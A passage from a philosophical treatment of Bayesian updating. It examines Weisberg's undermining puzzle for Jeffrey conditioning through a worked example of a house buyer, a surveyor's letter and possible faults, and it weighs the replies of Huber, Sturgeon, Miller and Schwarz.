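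The regress matters more to a theory of all justification than to the buyer. Allowing for a 5% chance of misreading moved the credence in H from 0.9 to 0.88. If the buyer gave a further fault a credence of 0.001, allowing for it would lower the credence in H by less than 0.001. The further fault would matter only if the buyer later learned that it had occurred, and a buyer who had kept the original table could then start again from it. Starting again is sensible, but it is not conditioning, which updates present credences and has no step for withdrawing evidence.

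### Removing a certainty

News that R is false is a harder case. Suppose the agency rings to say that the letter in the buyer's envelope was about the house next door, and that the surveyor has not yet written about this one. After conditioning on R, the buyer has zero credence in this news. Under the usual definition, any credence conditional on it is zero divided by zero, so strict conditioning does not determine the buyer's new credences.

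The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published a more general definition of conditional probability in 1933. Mathematicians need it because a quantity that varies continuously usually has probability zero of taking any exact value. If someone picks a number at random between 0 and 1, the probability of exactly 0.3 is zero, yet a person can learn that it was 0.3 and revise other opinions in response. Kolmogorov treated "the number is 0.3" as one of a family of things the person might have learned, and required that the conditional probabilities across the family average out to the original unconditional ones.

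A buyer who updates with probabilities of this kind can lose a certainty. Their credences conditional on the envelope having held the wrong letter could be 0 in R and 0.5 in H. When the agency rings, they adopt those values and lose the certainty they acquired on Monday.

This method has two limitations. First, the averaging requirement puts almost no constraint on what the buyer should think given any single proposition of probability zero, because that proposition adds nothing to the average. The buyer's other credences therefore do not determine the figure of 0.5, and the buyer has to supply it by judgement. Second, Kolmogorov's definition agrees with the ordinary one whenever the news had a credence above zero. The buyer's credence in M was 0.05, so a buyer who was certain of R would remain certain of it after learning M. The method can correct a certainty when the buyer learns something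 they had given zero credence, but not when they learn of a fault they had merely thought unlikely.

### Huber's defence of the buyer who recorded nothing

Conditioning on R or A means giving up Jeffrey's rule for this case. Huber thinks there was nothing wrong with the rule. In Huber's version of Weisberg's puzzle, Sophia looks at a sock, and four constraints on her credences each seem plausible.

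- Before looking, her credence that the sock is red is 0.1.
- Looking raises it to 0.9, through a Jeffrey update on "red" and "not red".
- On becoming certain that the lighting makes all socks look red, she returns to 0.1.
- Before looking, she regards the lighting as irrelevant to the colour of the sock.

By the theorem, no one can satisfy all four. Weisberg blames the Jeffrey update. Huber keeps the update and rejects the return to 0.1.

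Huber argues that the inputs to Jeffrey's rule must completely describe how the experience directly affected Sophia's opinions. If the only direct effect was on "red" and "not red", then Sophia did not also come to believe that she had seen the sock. For all she believes, she became more confident through sight, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality. Readers know from the story that she looked at the sock, but Sophia does not. News about the lighting therefore gives her no reason to revise an opinion that, as far as she can tell, had nothing to do with the light.

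Huber contrasts Sophia with someone who conditions on "the sock appears red". That person would probably become more confident that the lighting makes all socks look red, just as the buyer grew more suspicious that the surveyor might write "sound" about everything. Sophia's opinion of the lighting does not change, and Huber uses this to motivate the claim that she does not regard the lighting as a possible underminer. An unchanged opinion alone would not establish that claim. When the buyer conditioned on R with the original figures, the credence in D also stayed at 0.1, yet D became a complete undercutter. The credence in D had risen to 0.5 given an unsound house and fallen to about 0.06 given a sound one, and the two changes cancelled. Huber allows for such cases in a footnote, and bases the claim on the three constraints other than the return to 0.1.

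Huber's defence applies only to a very unusual person, someone with no idea what changed her probabilities. Huber says that if Sophia had "even the slightest of hunches" about the cause, her partition would have to include other propositions, and the paradox would not arise. The buyer has more than a hunch, since the letter is on the kitchen table. So Huber explains why the two-cell update is coherent, but also gives the buyer a good reason not to use it. Huber accepts part of this, and concludes that the puzzle may limit where Jeffrey's rule applies but does not make the rule invalid.

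Not knowing the cause probably does not justify ignoring D altogether, either. Suppose a buyer has forgotten why their credence in H is 0.9 and thinks the surveyor's letter and some sound piece of evidence are equally likely to be the cause. If learning D does not change that opinion, their credence in H should fall to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. It should stay at 0.9 only if they were certain that the letter was not the cause. Sophia's credences fit that certainty better than they fit ignorance of the cause.

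Huber mentions that Sophia could get the missing information from what Glenn Shafer calls a protocol, which specifies what a person might learn in each possible situation. The buyer's figures of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.45 serve this purpose. Philosophers have used protocols to solve the Monty Hall problem, where what you should infer when the host opens a door depends on how the host chose it. Likewise, the letter is weaker evidence if an unreliable surveyor writes "sound" every time.

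### Beliefs about where a belief came from

In *Higher-Order Beliefs and the Undermining Problem for Bayesianism*, Cassell similarly argues that Weisberg's description of his cases leaves out higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own beliefs. An example is the buyer's belief that their confidence in the house came from the letter. Cassell holds that we have to attribute such beliefs to the people in Weisberg's examples, and that once we do, rigid updating no longer prevents undermining.

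In *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, Sturgeon treats higher-order beliefs as part of what undercutting is. In Pollock's theory, an undercutter works by giving a reason to believe, roughly, that the evidence might have been the same even if the conclusion were false. Sturgeon offers cases meant to show that such a reason is neither necessary nor sufficient for undercutting.

A woman tastes some milk and judges that it is fine. Like most people, she thinks she is going by taste when she is really going by smell. Someone she trusts tells her that her nose is blocked and that she randomly hallucinates smells. She now has good reason to deny that her whole experience of the milk was due to its being fine, but she still believes the milk is fine, and Sturgeon thinks this is rational. In another case, a person whose eyes are shut assumes that the way things are about to look will not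 be due to the way they are. The person opens their eyes, sees something red and believes that it is red. Sturgeon says they should not believe this, because their assumption defeats the belief even though they had no reason to make it.

Sturgeon's explanation starts from an unpublished thought experiment by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A burglar is about to check a house for an alarm and will break in only if there seems to be none. Before looking, the burglar's credence in breaking in is 0.05 given an alarm and 0.95 given no alarm. The burglar looks, seems to see an alarm, and decides to leave. The two conditional credences should now be equal, because the burglar has decided based on how the house looked and will leave even if the alarm is a dummy. As David Lewis wrote in reply to Edgington, the alarm's influence on the decision is "over and done with". But a rigid update on "alarm"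 and "no alarm" would leave the conditional credences at 0.05 and 0.95.

Here the experience has removed a dependence between two propositions, whereas in Weisberg's cases it should create one. Sturgeon infers that people who look at something usually change their opinion of it and also register that the new opinion came from looking. A belief that a source is untrustworthy then undercuts an opinion exactly when the person thinks the opinion is strongly linked to that source, whether or not it really came from there. A rebutter works even if the person doesn't link the opinion to a particular source. For example, a crack in the wall counts against the house wherever the buyer's confidence came from.

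One can doubt the verdict about the milk. The woman's belief still depends on a nose she has been told not to trust, so perhaps she has an excuse for keeping the belief but no longer has good grounds for it. The same question arises for a buyer who was persuaded by the letter but thinks it was their own walk round the house that persuaded them. On Sturgeon's view, learning D should not trouble this buyer, although nothing they saw on the walk raised their confidence.

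The calculation with R also suggests that undercutting does not always require a higher-order belief, since R is about the surveyor and no proposition in that table is about the buyer's own opinions. The credence in H given D was 0.5 because the buyer had kept the evidence and an opinion about how each kind of surveyor produces it. Sturgeon's account fits better when a person has kept only the resulting confidence. They then need a belief about where that confidence came from to know how D should change it, and the size of the fall should depend on how sure they are of that origin.

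### When nobody can say what moved them

So the buyer should record R if they can, which depends on the kind of evidence. A letter, a laboratory printout or a poll has content that someone can write down and check later. In an example of Sturgeon's, a pollster finds that 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen Texan voters say they will vote Republican, and then learns that the respondents chose their answers by tossing coins. The pollster can keep the 87% as an accurate record of what people said and drop the conclusion about how Texans will vote.

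Konek's pathologist cannot keep a record like this. Like Jeffrey's listener, she may have no idea which features made her confident. Her visual system has processed the information without making it available to her for reasoning or decision. Konek takes this idea from the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz, who called awareness "a minority privilege" among neural processes. The pathologist cannot condition on propositions that describe the decisive features, because she has no opinion about them.

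She could still record her own verdict and treat her trained eye as the buyer treats the surveyor. Suppose that before looking she has a credence of 0.5 that the sample is a carcinoma and 0.1 that the slide was badly prepared. She knows from past cases that on good slides she reaches the verdict "probably carcinoma" for 83% of carcinomas and 17% of other samples, and that on bad slides she reaches it for half of each group. Conditioning on having reached this verdict gives her a credence in carcinoma of 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.80. If the laboratory then tells her that the slide was bad, her credence returns to 0.5.

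This works only if she has a track record from which to get the figures. A pathologist whose colleagues recheck her slides may have one, but hardly anyone has one for recognising a friend's voice in a crowd. She must also avoid counting the look twice, so if looking has already raised her probability to 0.8, she cannot treat her verdict as new evidence and raise it further. A short verdict also leaves out some of what she saw. She might call two slides "probably carcinoma" even though one looked to her like a much clearer case.

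Many reports can be put into words only in part. Suppose the surveyor delivers Monday's verdict in person. The buyer conditions on the words and reaches 0.9. Something in the surveyor's manner, which the buyer could not describe, then raises the figure to 0.95, and the buyer treats this as a Jeffrey update on H and not-H. The odds on H go from 9:1 to 19:1, a Bayes factor of about 2.1, and the odds on H given D rise by the same factor, from 1:1 to 2.1:1. When the buyer learns D, their credence falls from 0.95 to 0.68 rather than to 0.5, because learning D removes the effect of the surveyor's words but not of the surveyor's manner. To remove both, the buyer would have had to respond to the manner by updating their credences in combinations of H and D, instead of their credence in H alone.

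## Put the suspected fault into the partition

A buyer who cannot describe the surveyor's manner cannot condition on a description of it. They can still use Jeffrey's rule to prepare for later news about the surveyor. To do this, they let the experience change their credences in the four combinations of H and D, not just in H and not-H as in the earlier update.

Suppose Monday's report has this effect.

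| Cell | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| House sound, D true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| House not sound, D true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| House sound, D false | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| House not sound, D false | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The credence in H is now 0.05 + 0.85 = 0.9, and the credence in D is still 0.1. On Wednesday the buyer learns D, drops the last two rows and rescales the first two, so the credence in H falls to 0.5. The final column matches the one that conditioning on R produced, although this update doesn't use a proposition about what the surveyor said.

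The update is rigid on all four cells, as Jeffrey's rule requires. Take the proposition that the house will need no repairs next year, and suppose the buyer gives it a credence of 0.8 if the house is sound and 0.3 if it is not, whatever the surveyor is like. The report leaves those conditional credences alone. By Jeffrey's formula, the buyer's overall credence in a year without repairs rises from 0.55 to

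0.8 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.75.

When the buyer learns D, the probability of H falls back to 0.55, whereas after the two-cell update it would have stayed at 0.75. The buyer doesn't have to remember which of their other opinions rested on the report, because the change in the probability of H adjusts all of them.

### Why the theorem no longer applies

Weisberg's theorem still holds, but it concerns the independence of cells from propositions outside the partition. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, a later paper by Miller, points out that the puzzle therefore arises only if exactly one of the belief and its underminer is a cell. In the four-cell update, neither is a cell. Each cell settles whether D is true, so D was never independent of the cells. Before the report, the buyer's credence in D was 0.1, but given "house sound, D true"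 it was 1.

H is now made up of two cells, so a rigid update can change credences conditional on H. Supposing that the house is unsound now makes the buyer more suspicious of the surveyor, as it did when the buyer conditioned on R.

The buyer has given the same report two Bayes factors. The factor is 17 if D is false and the surveyor's verdicts track the truth, which moves the odds on H from 1:1 to 17:1, and 1 if D is true and they do not, which leaves the odds at 1:1. The two-cell update applied a factor of 9 in both cases.

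A fault need not make a report worthless. Miller considers drugs that only somewhat impair colour vision, and lets the look of the bike count for something even supposing you have taken them. Suppose the buyer worries that the surveyor is careless, and that a careless surveyor's report of "sound" has a Bayes factor of 1.5. If the credence in carelessness is 0.1, the two cells where the surveyor is careless go from 0.05 each to 0.06 for H and 0.04 for not-H. For H to reach 0.9, the other two must go to 0.84 and 0.06. Learning that the surveyor is careless then lowers the credence in H to 0.6, a partial discount.

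### Finding the four numbers

The four credences sum to 1, so three judgements are enough to fix them. The buyer judges how confident they now are in the house (0.9), how likely the fault now seems (0.1), and how confident they would be in the house if they learned of the fault (0.5). The first cell is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and subtraction gives the other three.

None of these judgements requires a description of the evidence. Konek's pathologist could say that she is now 80% confident of a carcinoma, that the slide is no more likely to be bad than before, and that her impression of a bad slide would be no evidence either way. Her four cells are then 0.05 for carcinoma and 0.05 for no carcinoma on a bad slide, and 0.75 and 0.15 on a good one. If the laboratory tells her that the slide was bad, her confidence in a carcinoma returns to 0.5. She could have got the same result by conditioning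 on her own verdict, but only with a record of how often she reaches it on good and bad slides.

The three judgements can conflict. If the buyer would return to 0.5 on learning D, then half of their credence in D belongs to the cell where the house is unsound, and that amount is not available to H. In general,

q(H) ≤ 1 − q(D) × [1 − q(H | D)].

If D stays at 0.1 and the buyer plans a full discount, their credence in H can be no higher than 0.95, the figure to which the surveyor's manner had raised it. To keep it there, the buyer would have to be certain that the house is sound if the surveyor's verdicts track the truth, and a good manner is not enough to make them certain of that. The buyer should either settle on a lower credence in H or admit that the manner also made them less suspicious. If it lowered D to 0.06, for instance, the cells could be 0.03, 0.03, 0.92 and 0.02.

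A buyer who began with a credence of 0.3 in D could raise H to at most 0.85 on these terms. This limit doesn't show in the two-cell update, where a buyer can raise H to 0.99 while still thinking it fairly likely that the surveyor's verdict means nothing. A buyer who has to fill in all four cells will notice the limit.

### Jeffrey's own recipe

The four-cell partition uses a method that Jeffrey had already given for another purpose. An experience may change someone's credence in several propositions that do not form a partition, because more than one can be true or all can be false. Miller notes that Jeffrey called these "originating propositions" and combined them to form the cells. For each originating proposition, a cell includes either the proposition or its negation, so two propositions give up to four cells and three give up to eight.

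Many accounts of Jeffrey's rule, including those by Weisberg and Pryor, leave this step out, and Miller suspects that this is because of Jeffrey's best-known example. Someone sees a cloth in poor light and changes their credences in its being green, blue or violet. Strictly, these three propositions can be true or false in eight combinations. But the person is certain that the cloth has exactly one of these colours, which rules out five combinations, so the three colours can serve as the cells. That shortcut works for the cloth, but it gives no reason to think that "sound" and "not sound" are the right cells for the surveyor's letter.

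Miller's repair adds potential underminers to the originating propositions. The originating propositions are then "the bike is green" and "I have taken a drug that distorts colours" in the example of the child's bike, and H and D in the example of the house.

The credences in the originating propositions do not fix the credences in the cells. In Miller's example of the ball, the credence that it is red goes to 0.7 and the credence that it is spherical goes to 0.9. The credence that it is both can then be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7, so the credence in red given spherical can be anywhere from about 0.67 (0.6/0.9) to about 0.78 (0.7/0.9). The person has to settle on a credence that the ball is both before they can apply the rule.

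If the buyer's credence is 0.9 in H and 0.1 in D, their credence in both together can be anything from 0 to 0.1.

| q(H and D) | q(H given D) | What happens when the buyer learns D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | The buyer becomes certain that the house is sound |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | Nothing changes, as after the two-cell update |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | The buyer discounts the report completely |
| 0 | 0 | The buyer becomes certain that the house is unsound |

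So a person can decide exactly how much they trust the house and how much they trust the surveyor without deciding anything about the discount.

Miller uses this freedom to answer Weisberg. Following Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, Miller distinguishes two kinds of change in a person's credences. An experience makes "exogenous" changes directly, from outside the model, and the person then calculates the "endogenous" changes by the rule. Weisberg proves that this calculation cannot create a new dependence between a belief and its underminer. But the ordinary idea of undermining requires only that the dependence exist once you have seen the bike, and it could have entered with the exogenous changes.

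This answer works only when the evidence is uncertain. Someone who conditions strictly on a conjunction becomes certain of both conjuncts, so no underminer can lower their credence in either.

### Where the defenders disagree

Several philosophers have defended Jeffrey's rule against Weisberg by questioning the two-cell partition, but their defences differ somewhat. Wagner objected that Weisberg had chosen the wrong partition. Miller groups Wagner with those who think the rule does not apply when a belief is open to undermining, whereas Miller claims that it applies to every case of learning from perception. Wagner and Miller seem closer than this grouping suggests, since both keep the rule and change the cells. However, Wagner, like Jeffrey, treats rigidity as a condition to check, while Miller wants to guarantee it by putting into the partition every proposition whose relation to the belief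 ought to change.

Huber reaches the four cells by a different argument. For Huber, a fault can undo an update only if the experience affected the person's opinion of that fault. If the effect is direct, the fault belongs in the inputs and the person must use the finer partition. The effect may instead be indirect, because the fault was already relevant to one of the original cells. Huber adds that the experience determines which of these happens, rather than any rule of method.

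The indirect route is much less useful than Huber makes it sound. The two-cell update multiplied the odds on H by 9 conditional on any fault. Learning of a fault could therefore return the buyer to 0.5 only if their credence in H given that fault had been 0.1 before the report. Such a fault would have been strong evidence against the house from the beginning, as the subsidence next door was. So the indirect route gives the right figure only by coincidence, and a fault that purely undercuts the report has to enter through the inputs.

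Huber and Miller also disagree about what belongs in the inputs. Huber requires the inputs to describe everything the experience did directly and nothing else. Miller admits that seeing a ball will not usually directly affect your opinion about whether you have taken drugs, but puts the drugs into the partition anyway. The buyer's figures can support either view. The credence in D did not move, which suggests that the report had no direct effect on it. Yet the cell "not sound, D false" fell from 0.45 to 0.05 while "not sound, D true" stayed where it was. If the right partition captures how the evidence redistributes credence, it must separate those two cells.

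The disagreement matters for someone whose experience affected only H and not-H. On Huber's view, this person has nothing to correct, because they have no idea that the surveyor was involved. Miller's proposal implies that they should have responded differently. Miller's advice is better for a buyer who has the surveyor's letter.

*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* gives up the search for a single partition that serves every proposition. Instead, it updates one proposition at a time ("targeted updating"), so it leaves q(H | D) open. The paper also grants that Weisberg's other problems for the rule remain, and holds that the problem of where the inputs come from becomes more pressing once we see how much they depend on background information.

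### The number of cells

Weisberg considered this repair in 2015, calling it "the appeal to richer inputs". Miller reports that Weisberg conceded that it gives the right results but made two objections to how it gets them.

The first difficulty is that the partitions become very large. A surveyor's verdict can go wrong for many reasons, and the partition has to include each possible fault. With one proposition about the house and ten faults that can occur in any combination, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 cells. With twenty faults there are more than two million. Nobody reading a letter can consider that many possibilities individually.

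The buyer can avoid some of this. Suppose D covers two faults that cannot both occur. The surveyor may have guessed (credence 0.06) or inspected the wrong house (credence 0.04). Each fault makes the verdict worthless, and neither has any bearing on whether the house is sound. The buyer can keep the four cells for H and D because, given D, the credence that the surveyor guessed is 0.6 whether or not the house is sound, and a rigid update preserves this. After the report, the credence in "sound and guessed" is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and so is the credence in "not sound and guessed". If the buyer then learns that the surveyor guessed, their credence that the house is sound correctly returns to 0.5.

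Combining faults in this way fails when they differ in severity. Suppose an inspection of the wrong house still deserved some weight, because houses in the street tend to be alike, and the right credence on learning of it might be 0.6. If the buyer combined this fault with guessing, their credence in H given D would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54. Their credence would fall to that value on learning of either fault, which is too high for guessing and too low for the wrong house. So the buyer needs one pair of cells for each degree of unreliability they want to distinguish, which may still be far fewer than one for each set of faults. Combining faults does not help with a fault that nobody has listed.

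Miller accepts that the partitions will be more complicated than a four-cell diagram. But far more propositions lie outside the partition than inside it, and the rule still determines the new credences in all of those outside. It determines the forecast about repairs, for example, and could determine the buyer's opinions about the resale price, the insurance premium and the neighbours' houses in the same way.

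### When every update obeys the rule

Weisberg's second objection is that the buyer has done the important work before applying the rule. The point is easiest to see in the extreme case that Jeffrey noted, where each of finitely many possibilities is its own cell. Any proposition X is then either true or false throughout a cell, so p(X | cell) is always 1 or 0. Jeffrey's formula reduces to

q(X) = the sum of the new credences in the cells where X is true.

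But every coherent set of new credences satisfies that, because it is just how credences add up. Any change of credence therefore agrees with Jeffrey's rule on a fine enough partition, as long as it does not raise any possibility's credence from zero.

If H and D are the only matters under consideration, the four cells are already the finest partition, and all four rows of the table of possible discounts count as correct uses of the rule. In one row, the buyer becomes certain that the house is sound on learning that the surveyor's verdicts are unconnected with the truth, which is absurd but doesn't break Jeffrey's rule. The four-cell update shows that the rule allows a proper discount, but not that it gives the buyer any reason to make one.

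Weisberg makes the complaint about a sock that looks red. To fill in the cells, a person has to work out how the look of the sock and their beliefs about optics together support new beliefs about its colour and the viewing conditions, which Weisberg says is "precisely the kind of work our update rule was supposed to do". The same problem arises with the surveyor. A buyer who conditions on R starts from their opinions about how often each kind of surveyor writes "sound" and calculates 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 and 0.05, whereas a buyer who uses the four-cell update has to supply those figures as inputs.

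### Miller's reply

Miller answers that Weisberg is demanding something no version of conditioning can provide, and distinguishes two ways to read the demand.

On one view, an updating rule should determine a person's new beliefs from their old beliefs and new experience. But experiences are not propositions, and people have credences only in propositions. Strict conditioning and Jeffrey's rule both start after an experience has changed some credences. If this is a fault, the two-cell and four-cell updates share it equally.

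Miller also considers philosophers who do not treat experiences as evidence. Jeffrey and Donald Davidson held that only beliefs can justify beliefs, and Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of what they know. Miller thinks this changes only the terminology. We would still want to know why one person's experience entitles them to a certain belief when another person, with the same beliefs, reached it by accident.

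On the other reading, the inputs should contain only the direct effects of experience, not those of background beliefs. Miller replies that ordinary uses of Jeffrey's rule fail this test too. A ball may look red, spherical, dirty, punctured and three feet to the left of a tree. Those five originating propositions give 32 cells. In one cell, the ball is red, not spherical, not dirty, punctured and not three feet to the left of the tree. Miller finds it implausible that looking at the ball directly produces a credence in that combination.

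This second reply has an exception, which Miller mentions in a footnote. When someone becomes certain of several propositions, their certainty in each settles their credence in every combination. Strict conditioning therefore does meet the second demand. This is an advantage for the buyer who can record R. They learn one thing for certain from experience, that the letter says "sound", and use their background opinions about surveyors when they apply the rule. In the four-cell update, they have to use those opinions before applying the rule, and nothing checks that they do so consistently.

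Miller concedes that moving the dependence out of the model makes Bayesian theory less explanatory, but argues that Bayesians already accept a similar loss in response to Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The probability axioms do not require anyone to favour green, so Bayesians have to add that some coherent starting credences are unreasonable. Miller sees no reason why a similar constraint on inputs should be worse.

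One reason is that a constraint on starting credences needs to be applied only once. If a buyer starts with sensible opinions about surveyors and conditions on what each letter says, those opinions already settle how to respond to every letter. With four-cell updates, the buyer has to make a fresh judgement after each letter, and could discount one properly and the next not at all without breaking any rule.

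Jeffrey was content to leave this to judgement. According to Konek, Jeffrey thought that turning perceptions into sensible inputs is a skill people learn in a particular field, such as at the laboratory bench, and that formal theory does not cover it. David Christensen objected in 1992 that this puts an important part of justification outside the theory. Training in pathology may also teach only half of the skill the four-cell update requires. Colleagues can check whether a pathologist recognises carcinomas, and her confidence will improve with practice. But she will learn how far to trust her impression of a bad slide only if someone shows her bad slides and tells her the answers.

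How much of Weisberg's objection survives depends on the fault. D says that the verdict is unconnected with the truth, so on the supposition of D the report should not move the odds on H. That follows from what D means, and it gives the buyer a definite constraint on the inputs:

q(H | D) = p(H | D).

The constraint excludes every row in the table of discounts except the one with 0.05. It is not part of Jeffrey's rule, but it is hardly arbitrary, and it doesn't require a theory of experience.

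The constraint does not determine how likely D should be after the report. If an unreliable surveyor writes "sound" about every house, the credence in D ought to rise to about 0.20. The right probabilities for the four cells are then about 0.10, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.04, but the buyer cannot derive them from the rule or the meaning of D. Partial faults raise the same difficulty, because "careless" does not imply a Bayes factor of 1.5. In both cases the buyer needs opinions about how surveyors behave, and Weisberg is right that the rule does not supply the step from those opinions to the cell probabilities.

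### Whether experience can supply the inputs

Schwarz's note *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* agrees that Weisberg was wrong to assume a two-cell partition, but argues that needing a finer partition weakens the case for using Jeffrey's rule. When you look at a cloth in dim light, the cells have to cover the lighting, the condition of your eyes and whether you are dreaming. One of the main arguments for the rule was that people can rarely find a sentence that captures exactly what they have observed. They are not much better off if they have to find an elaborate partition instead. Someone with opinions about only a few matters may have no suitable partition except the trivial one.

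Schwarz also doubts that a person's old credences and new experience determine the right inputs. In one argument, Schwarz asks why your opinion of the light should affect what you conclude from the look of the cloth. The natural answer is that a green cloth would probably look that way in white light but not in other light. But this answer requires a prior opinion about how likely that look was, and Jeffrey introduced the rule for people who have no such opinion.

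The buyer's constraint on D avoids part of this difficulty. The buyer can judge that a verdict unconnected with the truth is no evidence without predicting what the surveyor's manner would be like, but would have to predict it to justify a factor of 17 when D is false. Similarly, the pathologist can explain why her impression counts for nothing on a bad slide, but she can only point to her training to justify how much it counts on a good one.

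Schwarz's other argument uses Daniel Garber's variant of the cloth example. You glimpse the cloth, and your credence that it is green rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A moment later you have an identical glimpse, which should hardly change your opinion, since you learn nothing new from it. But your credence of 0.4 does not show that you have already had this experience. If you had reached 0.4 in some other way, the same glimpse should have changed your opinion. Your memory may not help either, because if you could not describe the first glimpse precisely, you may not know that the second matches it. Schwarz calls these arguments plausible but not conclusive.

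Adding D to the partition does not prevent the buyer from counting the letter twice. Suppose the buyer rereads the letter on Tuesday and again multiplies the odds on H by 17 where D is false. Those odds go from 17:1 to 289:1, and the overall credence in H rises from 0.9 to about 0.95, although the buyer has learned nothing since Monday. Learning D would still return the credence in H to 0.5, so the discount works even though the credence was too high beforehand.

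In practice the buyer knows that it is the same letter without having to describe their experience. The four credences do not include that fact, so the buyer must separately keep the belief that they have already counted this letter. A buyer who can identify the letter well enough to believe this can usually write down what it says and condition on R.

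## Allow for faults nobody has thought of

A buyer who puts D into the partition can discount Monday's report if D turns out to be true, but some other fault may come to light instead. Suppose the agency admits on Wednesday that its new software attached about nine in ten of Monday's verdicts to the wrong addresses. Call this news F. The software has no bearing on whether the house is sound, or on whether this surveyor's verdicts are connected with the truth. F is therefore independent of all four combinations of H and D, so by the many-cell version of Weisberg's theorem, learning F leaves the buyer's credence in H at 0.9, even though the letter probably describes another house.

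The buyer could have listed software faults in advance, but no list is complete. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* ends its list of what the cells must cover with "and so on". Anyone who builds the partition has to replace that phrase with one or more cells.

### One proposition for every fault

Let G be the proposition that, for whatever reason, the content of this report does not depend on the truth. G is true if the surveyor guessed, the agency mixed up its letters, or something happened that the buyer could not have described beforehand. The buyer updates over the four combinations of H and G, however many faults are possible.

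Suppose the buyer's credence in G is 0.1. D is one way for G to be true, so its credence must now be lower than in the earlier examples. Suppose it is 0.06, which leaves 0.04 for all the other ways G could be true.

Nobody in the debate over Weisberg's puzzle seems to call such a proposition a "generic defeater". The proposition is best seen as a compact form of the partition Miller proposed, which lists every potential underminer separately. Miller did not suggest combining the underminers into one, even in reply to Weisberg's complaint about their number.

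Huber uses a similar proposition for another purpose, to illustrate a rival rule of Gallow's. In Huber's example, Sophia's evidence is that the sock is red, provided that the lighting is not misleading "and everything else is normal as well". If anything is abnormal, she has no evidence. Suppose she begins with credence 0.9 that everything is normal and, independently, 0.1 that the sock is red. Gallow's first rule then gives her a credence of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 that it is red, and her credence returns to 0.1 if she learns of any abnormality. The negation of Huber's proviso plays the same role as G, although Huber does not present it as a way to deal with unforeseen faults.

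An older relative is Pollock's idea that every undercutter supports one general claim about the link between evidence and conclusion. Sturgeon finds that Pollock never settled on a wording for that claim, and compares three candidates:

- The evidence does not exist because the conclusion is true.
- It is not the case that the evidence would be absent unless the conclusion were true.
- The evidence does not guarantee the conclusion in the present circumstances.

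Sturgeon argues that these are not equivalent, so the buyer has to choose a meaning for G. The third wording would be too broad, because even a careful surveyor sometimes passes an unsound house, so G would be true of nearly every letter. A better definition of G is that the process behind the letter was as likely to produce "sound" for an unsound house as for a sound one. It follows that q(H | G) = p(H | G), the same constraint that followed from the meaning of D.

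### How an unlisted fault takes effect

Learning F should now lower the credence in H. The calculation needs five assumptions.

- The buyer's credence in G is 0.1 both before and after the report.
- The report is no evidence about the house if G is true, so q(H | G) = 0.5. For H to reach 0.9 overall, q(H | not-G) must be 0.85/0.9, or about 0.944.
- The buyer's credence in G given F, before the report, is 0.9.
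- F is irrelevant to H once the buyer knows whether G is true.
- The update on the report is rigid on the four cells.

By the fourth assumption, F is equally probable in the two cells where G is true, and equally probable in the two where G is false. Rigidity carries those probabilities through the update. Since the credence in G did not change either, q(G | F) is still 0.9, and

q(H | F) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.944 = 0.54.

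The result is a little above 0.5 because about one letter in ten went to the right address. If F had implied G, the buyer would have returned to exactly 0.5.

F does not appear in any cell, and the buyer did not need an opinion about it on Monday. F moves the odds on G from 1:9 to 9:1, so it must be 81 times as probable if G is true as if G is false. Only that ratio affects the result, because whatever probability the buyer would have given a software fault beforehand cancels out.

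Someone who had never thought of F can therefore judge the ratio on Wednesday. Strictly, this goes beyond conditioning, which requires an old credence given F. Konek's updating rule similarly lets a person wait until after an experience to estimate how probable it was in each possibility, provided the estimates fit the ones they used earlier.

Because G concerns one report, it can also represent faults that only sometimes spoil a verdict. With the figures above,

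q(H | F) = 0.944 − 0.444 × q(G | F).

If the software had misdirected half the letters, the credence in H would fall to 0.72. A credence of about 0.78 in G represents the careless surveyor in the earlier example, whose report warranted a final credence of 0.6. The buyer no longer needs another pair of cells for each degree of unreliability.

G cannot represent a fault that reverses the verdict, so a buyer who takes such a fault seriously needs separate cells for it. Suppose the agency printed its form with the "sound" and "unsound" boxes swapped. With the figures used for reliable surveyors, a letter that reads "sound" would then lower the credence in H to 0.15/1.10, or about 0.14, but no choice of credence in G can bring the credence in H below 0.5. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* uses a similar example, the theory "my experiences are all misleading", on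 which seeing a red hat is evidence that the hat is not red.

Combining faults that would produce favourable letters at different rates also has a drawback. On Konek's account, two possibilities belong in different cells if the experience was more probable in one than in the other, so a form that prints "sound" by default should be in a different cell from software that shuffles addresses. A favourable letter should make the buyer more suspicious of the default form, but it won't if they have combined the two faults. The discount still works, though, because their credence in H is 0.5 given either fault.

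### News that also bears on the house

The fourth assumption fails when F is evidence about the house as well as the report. Suppose the buyer learns that the surveyor never entered the cellar because it was flooded. Before the report, the buyer's credence in G given this news would have been 0.9, as with the software fault. But a flooded cellar is three times as likely in an unsound house as in a sound one, whether or not G is true.

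The table multiplies each credence by the relative probability of the news in that cell, with the lowest set to 1.

| Cell | After the report | Software fault | Product | Flooded cellar | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sound, G true | 0.05 | 81 | 4.05 | 81 | 4.05 |
| House not sound, G true | 0.05 | 81 | 4.05 | 243 | 12.15 |
| House sound, G false | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| House not sound, G false | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |
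| Total | 1 | | 9.00 | | 17.20 |

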